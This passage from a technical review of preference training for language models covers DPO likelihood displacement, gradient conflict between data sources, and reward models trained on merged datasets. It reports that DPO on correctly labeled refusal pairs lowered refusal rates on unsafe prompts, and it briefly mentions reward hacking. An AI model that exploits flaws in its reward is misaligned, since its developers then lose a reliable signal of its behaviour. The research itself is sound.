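The model now ranks "No" above "Never", as labeled, but its most likely answer is "Yes". "No" and "Never" were so similar that the difference between them pointed toward the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. For longer responses, their analysis leads to a similarity score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

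CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall. When the team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the size of the fall followed the score exactly. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the size of the fall.

In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from models that already refused most such requests, and labeled refusals as better. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on pairs of refusals caused a similar drop. A safety source can therefore weaken refusals even when all its labels correctly favor safety.

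Razin and colleagues prove that additional preference pairs can make a chosen response's probability fall further, most obviously when the response chosen for one prompt is the rejected response for another. This would happen if a safety source chose a stock refusal and another source rejected the same refusal as needless. They also show that additional pairs can lower a chosen response's probability when their preferences are quite distinct from those in its own pair. Their experiments trained on one dataset at a time, so the link to mixing sources is theoretical.

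Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, studied pairs of responses that a judge scored almost equally. "Margin" here means the gap between the judge's two ratings, not the model's margin. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that win rates fell as the gap narrowed. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap below 1 point, so an AI-judged source can add many closely rated pairs to a pool.

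These pairs were still useful with a different loss. Pang and colleagues used DPO on the clear pairs and then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 closest ones. (Their method is also called MixDPO but is unrelated to the one from Imai and colleagues.) On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9.4 percent with ordinary DPO to 14.4 percent. On Arena-Hard, which also measures win rates, it fell from 20.4 to 16.6 percent. The AlpacaEval gain also depended on the cutoff. When about a quarter of the pairs went to supervised fine-tuning instead of about a tenth, the win rate dropped to 6.5 percent, below ordinary DPO.

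Pang and colleagues suggest that close pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, but some of their own results count against this. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores did not improve on ordinary DPO. The adjusted win rate was 8.1 percent when they kept 90 percent of the data and 6.2 percent when they kept half. They also found that pairs with small rating gaps tended to have responses that an embedding model placed further apart. They attribute this to weaknesses in the embedding model. It could also mean that close ratings and similar responses are separate problems, and that many close pairs do harm because the judge's choice between two quite different answers was nearly arbitrary.

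## What do gradients reveal about conflict between sources?

The formula for how one pair changes another pair's margin extends to whole sources. A source's gradient is the average of its pairs' gradients, and the dot product of two sources' gradients predicts how training on one source will change the loss on the other. This prediction is easy to derive, but the dot product is hard to measure in a large model, and a negative value doesn't always mean that pooling the sources will do harm.

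### The first-order rule

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on sources A and B at the same parameters θ. One step of gradient descent on B, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −ηg_B. Expanding A's loss around θ gives

L_A(θ − ηg_B) = L_A(θ) − η g_A·g_B + (η²/2) g_Bᵀ H_A g_B + …

where H_A is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply A's loss curves. For a small step the terms after the dot product are negligible, so

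ΔL_A ≈ −η g_A·g_B

A positive dot product means that the step on B also lowers A's loss, and a negative one means that it raises A's loss. The gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

cos(g_A, g_B) = g_A·g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

Gradient conflict is a negative cosine. The division makes different runs comparable, but it discards the lengths, which matter when sources are pooled. A pooled step follows w_A g_A + w_B g_B, where w_A and w_B are the mixture weights. Substituting this step into the rule shows that A's loss rises only if

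cos(g_A, g_B) < −(w_A ‖g_A‖) / (w_B ‖g_B‖)

If sources A and B have equal weights and their gradients are equally long, A's loss still falls when the cosine between the gradients is −0.9, but only a twentieth as fast as it would if the whole step followed A's gradient. If B's gradient is instead three times as long as A's, A's loss rises whenever the cosine is below −1/3.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, because the average gradient still lowers the combined loss. They expect serious harm when the gradients point in opposing directions, one is much longer than the other, and the loss has high curvature. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the first-order rule predict losses that are too low for both tasks. Suppose η is 0.1, the pooled gradient has length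 2, and its dot product with g_A is 0.5. The rule predicts that A's loss will fall by 0.05. If A's loss has a curvature of 5 in the direction of the step, the second-order term adds 0.10, and the loss rises by 0.05 instead.

Yu and colleagues also prove that three conditions are together sufficient for their correction, which removes the opposed part of each gradient, to outperform an ordinary step: high curvature, a large enough learning rate, and a cosine between the gradients no higher than −Φ, where Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). For gradients of equal length, Φ is 1, so the guarantee applies only when they point in exactly opposite directions. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 meets the cosine condition. Yu and colleagues observed all three conditions together in a neural network, but their experiments used images and simulated robots rather than preference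 pairs.

### A conflict that improves the model

Consider a reward model that adds up two features of a response, quality and length, each multiplied by a learned weight. In source A, the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by 1 unit of quality and 2 units of length, written (1, 2). In source B the difference is (1, −2), so the chosen response is better but shorter. Both weights start at zero, which makes every margin zero and gives each pair a gradient of −0.5 times its difference. The gradient cosine is

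(1 × 1 + 2 × (−2)) / (√5 × √5) = −0.6

The table shows the result of one step with η = 1. In the last row, all of B's feature differences are three times as large, which leaves the cosine at −0.6 but triples the length of B's gradient.

| Training step | Learned weights (quality, length) | Margin on A's pair | Margin on B's pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| B alone | (0.5, −1.0) | −1.5 | 2.5 |
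| A and B in equal parts | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B in equal parts, B's differences tripled | (1.0, −1.0) | −1.0 | 9.0 |

A model trained on either source alone relies on length and misranks the other source's pair. In the equal pool, the length components cancel, so the model learns quality alone and ranks both pairs correctly. It would also correctly rank a new pair whose chosen response is one unit better and one unit shorter, which a model trained on A alone would misrank. If training continues, the cosine between the two sources' gradients stays at −0.6, although both losses keep falling.

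In the last row, the larger gradient from B dominates and leaves A's pair misranked. The next step corrects this, because A's pair now has a weight of σ(1) = 0.73 and B's pair has almost none. The margins become 0.8 for A and 5.7 for B. A single measurement of conflict can therefore reflect an imbalance that training is about to correct.

Pooling the data works because the two sources agree about quality and disagree only about length, which is a shortcut. If A's annotators really did want longer answers, the same cancellation would be interference. The cosine between the two gradients would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the part that cancels was worth learning.

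### Eight runs with measured gradients

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured gradient cosines in real preference training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. They took two objectives from each of four datasets and tested both orders. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with 84 million parameters, or about 1 percent of the model. Each stage was one pass over up to 9,000 pairs, which took about 281 steps on HH-RLHF, 875 on UltraFeedback, and 58 or 69 on the smaller HelpSteer2 sets.

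They report accuracy relative to the original model, meaning the share of held-out pairs on which training has increased the preference for the chosen response. A score of 50 percent is therefore neutral. During the second stage, they compare the current gradient with the earlier objective's gradient on a fixed batch. The table tracks the earlier objective through the second stage.

| Dataset and order | Accuracy on the earlier objective (%) | Average margin on the earlier objective | Gradient cosine |
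|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0 → 61.4 | 0.93 → 0.71 | −0.004 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1 → 55.4 | 0.73 → 0.23 | −0.007 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 | 4.05 → 3.78 | 0.000 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 → 57.0 | 0.93 → 0.72 | −0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6 → 95.9 | 14.07 → 16.93 | −0.003 |
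| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3 → 57.4 | 0.62 → 1.23 | +0.028 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1 → 87.8 | 8.20 → 15.11 | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4 → 84.1 | 5.33 → 13.11 | −0.001 |

The gradient cosines did not distinguish runs in which one objective harmed another from runs in which it helped. Harmlessness training cut helpful accuracy on HH-RLHF by 10.7 points, while the two UltraFeedback objectives helped each other, yet every cosine was close to zero. The highest, +0.028, came from a run in which accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Across the eight runs, the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the change in accuracy and 0.48 with the change in margin, both below the roughly 0.74 needed to stand out from chance with so few runs.

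Individual pairs also changed in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the pairs by their margin per token after the first training stage. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, only 39 percent of the helpful pairs improved. The quarter that the model had been most confident about lost 0.093 on average, while the quarter it had been least confident about didn't change. In UltraFeedback, the quarter it had been most confident about gained the most, by 0.81 in one training order and 1.03 in the other.

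Bhandari and colleagues conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of the losses, and suggest drift, unequal signal strength or lack of continued exposure to the earlier data. They call their evidence suggestive. But these explanations don't really exclude opposition, because a series of small steps can lower the average helpful margin only if the steps together move against the direction that raises it, unless curvature within the individual steps accounts for the loss. Drift might explain why the steps moved that way.

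The measured cosine is also too small to explain the effect. Under plain gradient descent, with gradients of similar length, a cosine of −0.007 means that a harmlessness step undoes 0.7 percent of what a helpfulness step achieves. The experiment used about as many harmlessness steps as helpfulness steps, and the harmlessness steps undid 69 percent of the helpful margin.

The UltraFeedback results are an unintended check on the gradient measurement. Training on honesty alone brought instruction-following accuracy to 85.8 percent, slightly above the 85.1 percent from training on instruction-following itself. Objectives with this much transfer between them should have clearly aligned gradients, but the measured cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. The procedure most likely couldn't detect alignment or opposition of the size present.

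The evidence is also limited because each run has only five to eight gradient measurements and, apparently, one random seed. In addition, the runs trained on the sources sequentially. Pooled training partly corrects a fall in one source's margins, so the same two sources could interfere less when pooled, but these runs can't show how much less.

### How noise shrinks a cosine

A gradient computed from a few pairs is the source's true gradient plus noise from the choice of pairs. In a space with many dimensions, two independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to both true gradients. On average the noise leaves the dot product unchanged, but it lengthens both measured gradients, so the cosine shrinks toward zero. If ν is the variance of the noise divided by the squared length of the true gradient, then

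measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √[(1 + ν_A)(1 + ν_B)]

When the noise variance is nine times the signal in both gradients, the measured cosine shrinks tenfold, so a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as about −0.05. When it is 99 times the signal, the same conflict is measured as −0.005, which is within the range that Bhandari and colleagues report. Averaging over n independent pairs divides the noise-to-signal ratio by n, so the problem is worst with small batches. They computed the current gradient from at most 32 pairs, or 8 for UltraFeedback. GPU memory limited the fixed batch for the earlier objective, and they don't give its size. They reused that batch throughout a run, so averaging over several measurements wouldn't remove its noise.

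Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, measured this kind of noise directly, though in supervised training of a vision-language model. For 100 tasks, they compared the gradient from a small sample with the gradient from 1,000 examples of the same task:

| Examples in the sample | Average cosine with the 1,000-example gradient |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.762 |
| 200 | 0.847 |
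| 500 | 0.940 |

These numbers make the small samples look more reliable than they are, because the samples are part of the 1,000 examples they are compared with. Corrected for this overlap, the first row implies that two separate samples of 50 from the same task would have a cosine of only about 0.44.

Preference gradients could be even noisier. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) describes gradient directions in language-model alignment as particularly noisy because there are so many parameters. DPO also subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, which removes much of what the two responses have in common. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) found that more than 90 percent of the entries in DPO gradients were near zero in five models with up to 9 billion parameters, compared with 4 to 20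 percent in supervised fine-tuning.

Sasaki and Sato then measured the overlap between sources in two small GPT-2 models. They computed the dot product between the direction in which training on HH-RLHF's helpful pairs moves the model and the average gradient of another source's margins. With the harmless pairs as the other source, the smaller model's value was 0.258 with DPO and 9.12 with supervised fine-tuning. Across both models, and with either the harmless pairs or UltraFeedback as the other source, the DPO values were 11 to 35 times smaller than the supervised fine-tuning values.

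They describe this as a reduction in interference, but a positive dot product means training on one source raises the other's margins. The small values therefore show little overlap, whether helpful or harmful. Part of the gap comes from scale, since the DPO gradients include the factor β, which is usually well below 1, and the dot product isn't divided by the gradients' lengths. The cancellation also depends on wording that the two responses share, so it should be weaker for sources whose paired responses differ greatly.

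### Baselines from a single source

A split-half baseline shows how far noise has shrunk a cosine. It compares gradients from two separate batches of the same source, at the same parameters and with the same batch size as the main measurement. Without noise the cosine would be 1, so the measured value, r, gives the reliability of a batch of that size. The corrected cosine between A and B is then

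cos(A, B) ≈ measured cosine / √(r_A r_B)

In the example with nine times as much noise as signal, both reliabilities are 0.1, and dividing −0.05 by 0.1 recovers the true value of −0.5. The interpretation of the HH-RLHF result depends on the baseline. If the reliabilities were 0.5, the measured −0.007 would correspond to −0.014, which is almost orthogonal, but if they were 0.01, it would correspond to −0.7, a severe conflict. Bhandari and colleagues report no same-objective comparison in the main text or the appendix, so their measurements are compatible with either case.

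When the reliabilities are tiny, a small error in r changes the corrected value greatly, so larger batches are a better remedy. Repeating the measurement on many batches would also show whether a value such as −0.007 differs from zero. The typical cosine between two random directions in 84 million dimensions, about 0.0001, isn't a safe estimate of the cosine expected by chance, because gradient noise is concentrated in far fewer directions.

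Comparisons within one source also show how common gradient conflict is. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, trained vision models on tasks such as labeling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. They compared the gradients of two tasks on the same image with the gradients of one task on two images, and found no consistent sign that conflict was specific to having several tasks. On the street scenes, the variation between tasks fell entirely within the variation between images. On a dataset of faces, the reverse was mostly true. Gradient length distinguished the two cases more clearly, differing more between tasks than between images in every setting. A negative cosine between the gradients of a helpfulness pair and a safety pair is therefore weak evidence that the sources conflict until someone has checked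 how often two helpfulness pairs conflict.

Differences in prompts also complicate the interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds that, in molecular property prediction, gradient similarity stops tracking the relationship between two tasks when they share fewer than 30 percent of their molecules. Below that level, the similarity mostly reflects which molecules each task contains. In the HH-RLHF runs, the helpful and harmless sets shared 0.86 percent of their prompts. The first-order rule still holds, because a step on one source affects the other whatever makes their gradients similar or opposed. But the cosine no longer isolates disagreement about what makes a response good.

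### The step that training actually takes

The first-order rule assumes that training moves the parameters straight down the gradient. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, derive the corresponding rule:

ΔL_A ≈ −η Σ_k g_A,k u_k / (√v_k + ε)

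For each parameter k, u_k is the averaged gradient, v_k the averaged squared gradient, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division can reverse the sign of the effect. In the example with quality and length, the raw dot product between A and B is 0.25 × (1 − 4) = −0.75. Suppose gradients for the length weight have typically been five times as large as those for the quality weight. Dividing by these sizes changes the result to 0.25 × (1 − 4/5) = +0.05, so an Adam step on B would slightly lower A's loss. Liu and colleagues show the opposite reversal in a two-objective problem, where Adam raised a loss that the original gradient direction would have lowered.

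A measurement meant to predict the effect of training should therefore use Adam's update instead of the second raw gradient. The data-selection method *LESS* (2024) does this when it estimates the influence of individual examples, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains. Bhandari and colleagues compared raw gradients, so their cosine, even without noise, could have the wrong sign for the steps the optimizer took.

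Measuring only LoRA parameters is a smaller problem for these runs, since no other parameters changed. But it limits what the results imply for full fine-tuning, and it makes the cosine depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. LoRA represents each change to the model as the product of two matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the model the same but changes how much each contributes to the gradient.

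Bhandari and colleagues also compared the second stage's parameter change with the adapter (the full set of LoRA matrices) from the first stage, and again found cosines near zero. This comparison provides very little information, because nearly any later change would be orthogonal to that adapter. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in one matrix of each product and zeros in the other. With the usual settings, for 224 adapted weight matrices and a rank of 32, the random matrices have a combined length of about √(224 × 32/3) = 48.9. The adapters' measured lengths after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4, so their direction was almost entirely that of their random starting values. Subtracting those values first would have isolated what the model learned.

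### Does measured conflict predict the outcome?

Other studies also find near-zero cosines alongside large effects. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code. With reinforcement learning, the cosines between parameter changes from different tasks were about 0.00001, yet training on mathematics raised science accuracy from 34.9 to 42.5 percent. With supervised fine-tuning, the cosines were much larger, from about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value, but training on mathematics cut logic accuracy from 31 to 15 percent.

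Zhu and colleagues argue that orthogonal changes let tasks coexist. That could explain why training on one task doesn't harm another, but not why it improves the other. To first order, a change exactly orthogonal to the science gradient would not change science accuracy.

How often gradients conflict depends on the setting and the stage of training. *PiKE* (2025) reports that tasks in large-scale language-model training usually have aligned or nearly orthogonal gradients and rarely conflict. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) finds that models with many conflicts typically perform poorly, but also that conflicts become more common late in training while the loss keeps falling. This late increase is expected because the weighted gradients of two sources sum to zero at a minimum of the pooled loss, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both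 are zero. A cosine of −1 at that point means that training has reached a compromise, but doesn't show whether the compromise is better or worse than a specialist.

*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether conflict predicts final performance. They trained small models to draw simple colored grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them, using seven ways of combining the two tasks' gradients, three data mixtures and three random seeds. Across these 63 configurations, conflict early in training had a rank correlation of −0.20 with the final score, with a 95 percent interval from −0.46 to 0.08. One layer reached −0.36, which is not surprising when so many layers and measures are tested. Every run with one of the seven methods failed completely at drawing, although the average cosine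 between its gradients, 0.002, was almost the same as in ordinary training.

Jiang and colleagues also removed the conflict by subtracting the opposed part of one gradient, and the score changed by only 0.002, far less than the differences between random seeds. But the conflict was only 0.005 to begin with, on a scale where complete opposition would be 1, so the result is weak evidence about sources that oppose each other strongly. The correlations are also limited evidence, because they corrected for noise in the final scores but not in the gradients, which they measured on a fixed batch of 32 examples per task. With 63 configurations, they could also have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.36.

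*SPICE* (2026) reports a much stronger relationship, a correlation of −0.79 between an example's conflict with the average gradient and the gain from selecting it. However, this gain is an estimate of how much information the example adds, not a score on a separate test. The correlation may be strong partly because both conflict and gain depend on the gradients.

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, ordinary loss was a better guide to the final score than gradient conflict. The joint loss at the end of training had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the final score. A quarter of the way through training, the correlation was already −0.42, about twice as strong as that of early conflict. A developer who wants to know whether B is harming A could track A's loss on held-out pairs, which also requires no assumption about the optimizer or step size.

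## When do merged datasets improve a reward model?

Merging datasets helps a reward model most when one source has too little data for the model to learn the objective from that source alone, or when the labels are first made consistent across sources. Adding public pairs with their original labels usually helps little. In one comparison of 39 public datasets, a reward model trained on all of them did only about as well as the best models trained on a single dataset.

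### Transfer from one source to another

Training on source A and testing on source B measures how much of B's objective a model can learn from A. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from preference pairs labeled by a small model. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the datasets' original labels, and those runs are more informative about the sources. The tables give the accuracies (in percent) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three random seeds. RAIL is a dataset that scores responses on several responsible-AI criteria.

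| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH-RLHF helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| HH-RLHF helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
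| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

Each reward model trained on a single helpfulness dataset outperforms the others on that dataset's test. Transfer is worst between HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF, with a shortfall of almost 12 points in each direction, although both datasets are meant to measure helpfulness. Chosen responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF, and the datasets' prompts and annotation rules also differ, so the experiment can't show which difference accounts for the shortfall.

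On harmlessness, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF is the worst of the three on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test, and the model trained on RAIL, the smallest dataset, is the best. The order is the same for Qwen3-8B. A specialist's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit on what a pool could achieve. Adding RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF might raise accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF's test simply because the same distinction is clearer in RAIL. But models learn RAIL's objective poorly from PKU-SafeRLHF, and a symmetric measure such as the gradient cosine can't capture this difference between the two directions.

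Across both model families, models trained on a different dataset scored an average of 5.2 points lower than the specialist trained on the target dataset. The gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

Le and colleagues also report negative transfer between some safety datasets, but they use the term to mean that the larger model does worse on a new dataset than the small model that supplied its labels. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF after one method trained it on HH-RLHF's harmless pairs with the small model's labels, while the small model scored 88.0. With the original labels, Qwen3-8B scored 93.2. The larger model matched or beat the small one in all twelve combinations of safety datasets and model families when it learned from the original labels. The negative transfer therefore came from the weak labels and the training methods, not from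 incompatible sources. None of these models trained on two sources at once, so the results are evidence about compatibility, not interference.

### Pooling five sources

*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) pooled five sources: the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant (OASST1), WebGPT comparisons, and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Training on one source generally lowered accuracy on the others. The harmlessness data also shifted the model's rewards in the opposite direction from the other four sources.

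They then trained a model on all five sources together, sampling or repeating pairs so that each source supplied 40,000, and made one pass over the data. If the specialists used the same samples, each saw its source's data about as much as the pooled model did. The table shows the pooled model's accuracy minus the specialist's, in points.

| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summaries | Mean |
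|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | −2.8 | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −1.6 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models have enough capacity to absorb diverse preferences. The first three rows fit that explanation, but the step from 7 to 13 billion parameters doesn't, since the larger model lost accuracy on four of the five sources. Pythia and Llama 2 also differ in ways other than size. The means here are calculated from the five scores. The paper's own averages, which don't always match its scores, put the 13B specialists 0.6 points ahead.

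WebGPT gained the most in the two Llama models. It was the smallest source, with 17,106 training pairs, so reaching 40,000 meant using each pair more than twice. The specialist scored 67.1 percent at both sizes, which suggests it had learned all it could from those pairs, while the pooled model reached 72 percent. Most of the other differences are hard to distinguish from chance, because test sets of 900 to 2,400 pairs give each accuracy a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. However, the two HH-RLHF halves lost accuracy at every size, as expected from their opposed objectives.

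Pooling also affected calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match its actual accuracy. A reward model that gives the recorded choices a probability of 0.8 should be right about 80 percent of the time. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m and N is the total number of predictions. With Llama-2-7B, pooling raised mean accuracy but also raised this error from 0.033 to 0.057. Such a combination is to be expected where sources disagree, since the pooled average of their choice probabilities may describe none of them.

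A simple alternative to pooling is to train the five specialists separately and average their rewards. This did much worse, at 58.2 percent for Llama-2-7B against 70.1 percent for the pooled model. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence of conflict between the specialists. Scale may explain part of the gap, since they found that the specialists' rewards varied by different amounts, and the specialist whose rewards vary most would dominate a plain average even on prompts outside its specialty.

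Their own method, MORE, keeps the single pooled model but changes how much each source counts in each batch. It computes each source's gradient g_i on the final layer of the reward model, and then picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

λ = argmin ‖Σ_i λ_i g_i‖², with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1

Suppose two sources have orthogonal gradients of lengths 1 and 3. With equal weights, the second source's loss would fall nine times as fast as the first's. MORE weights the sources 0.9 and 0.1, so both losses fall at the same rate. This keeps a source with large gradients from dominating the batch's update.

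MORE didn't consistently improve accuracy. Compared with ordinary pooling, mean accuracy rose by 0.7 points for Pythia-1.4B, barely changed for the next two models and fell by 0.6 points for Llama-2-13B. Calibration improved at all four sizes. The researchers also sampled four responses per prompt from Alpaca-7B, a small assistant model, and fine-tuned it on the response with the highest reward. With Llama-2-7B reward models, GPT-4 preferred the assistant tuned using MORE in 45 percent of comparisons and the one tuned using ordinary pooling in 32 percent. The researchers credit the better calibration. But picking the best of four responses uses only their order, so the sizes of the rewards can't have made the difference directly. MORE must have ranked some responses differently, even though the two reward models were almost equally accurate (72.3 and 72.4 percent).

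### Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

When two objectives conflict, a developer can train a separate reward model for each. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, with one model for helpfulness and one for safety, but it still mixed data sources within each. It observed no negative transfer from open preference datasets and kept them alongside its own annotations, hoping for better generalization and less reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in the reward. The safety model's training data was 90 percent safety pairs and 10 percent helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness pairs were most useful for comparing two safe responses, where a safety label gives little guidance.

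The conflict still has to be resolved under this design, because the language model is still trained to optimize one number. An explicit rule for combining two scores now determines the outcome, rather than how many pairs each source happens to have in the training data.

### Reward models trained with DPO

A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, with its log-ratios as rewards, but such models appear to handle mixed data less well. *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of reward model: a standard one, a DPO model, and a hybrid that trains one shared network on both losses at once. The data came from the two halves of HH-RLHF, a safety dataset, human preferences from the AlpacaFarm project, and Chatbot Arena votes.

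DPO models trained on an even mixture of all five sources were considerably less accurate on Chatbot Arena and on the helpful pairs than DPO models trained on each source alone. The standard and hybrid models stayed closer to their single-source results. DPO could learn these two sources well separately. On Chatbot Arena, a DPO model based on Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained only on that source scored 81.9 percent, level with the hybrid model and above the standard model's 79.8 percent.

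The researchers suggest that DPO fits the most prominent features of the whole mixture at the expense of the rest. Having less training on each source may also have contributed. Their runs had 3,200 steps of 16 pairs by default, so a mixed run of that length would give each source about a fifth of the training that its specialist received. That alone doesn't explain why DPO suffered more than the other two methods, unless DPO also needs more examples to learn the same preference. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers used only one random seed.

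The same study tested transfer by training on one source and evaluating on others. These are the averages for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Reward model | Other sources in the same category (%) | Related parts of RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 70.3 | 82.0 |
| Standard | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| DPO | 61.2 | 53.5 |

Liu, Shen and colleagues blame the DPO model's bias toward its own style. Its reward comes from the probability of the text, so unfamiliar wording or length can distort the score regardless of the answer's quality. If they are right, another source must resemble the target in style to help a DPO reward model much, while a standard reward model can benefit from a wider range of sources.

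### Merging public datasets

The mixtures that developers use are much larger. Preference-700K combines eight sources, and at least two well-known reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, were trained on it. For Skywork-Reward (2024), the Chinese company Skywork AI instead selected about 80,000 pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) evaluated models from both datasets on seven benchmarks. FsfairX averaged 67.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 69.1.

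The apparent advantage of selection depends on the benchmark. The Skywork model led by 8.4 points on RewardBench and 8.9 on its harder successor, RewardBench 2. But it trailed by 3.6 points on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world task, and by 5.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether style biases a model's judgments. The two models also differ in base model and training procedure, so the data may not explain either result.

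In a cleaner comparison from the same paper, the researchers used the same procedure to train one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another model on all the data combined. Several of the 39 datasets were already mixtures. The table shows a selection. PPE Preference consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the Allen Institute for AI used the OLMo 2 mixture for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

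| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | RM-Bench | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets combined | 79.5 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| OLMo 2 mixture | 84.2 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Preference-700K | 85.6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 74.5 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
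| HH-RLHF harmless and red-teaming | 51.3 | 31.3 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 44.8 |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues stress that combining everything scored 0.5 points below the best single dataset. This difference is too small to show interference, since their results varied by up to 0.6 points when they trained on three similar subsets of data in another experiment. The best single dataset probably also benefited from luck, because its score is the highest of 39. The deficit comes entirely from the original RewardBench, which they criticize as a weak guide to performance elsewhere. On the other six benchmarks, the combined model averages 67.1, ahead of every single dataset, with the OLMo 2 mixture next at 66.9. Merging everything probably neither helped nor hurt much, which is still disappointing for so much additional data.

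The Chatbot Arena row shows how a benchmark can favor sources that resemble it. A model trained on 100,000 arena votes has the highest PPE Preference score of all 39 models, but scores more than 10 points below UltraFeedback on RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Someone who evaluated only on PPE Preference would conclude that every other source dilutes the arena data, while evaluating only on RM-Bench would lead them to leave the arena votes out.

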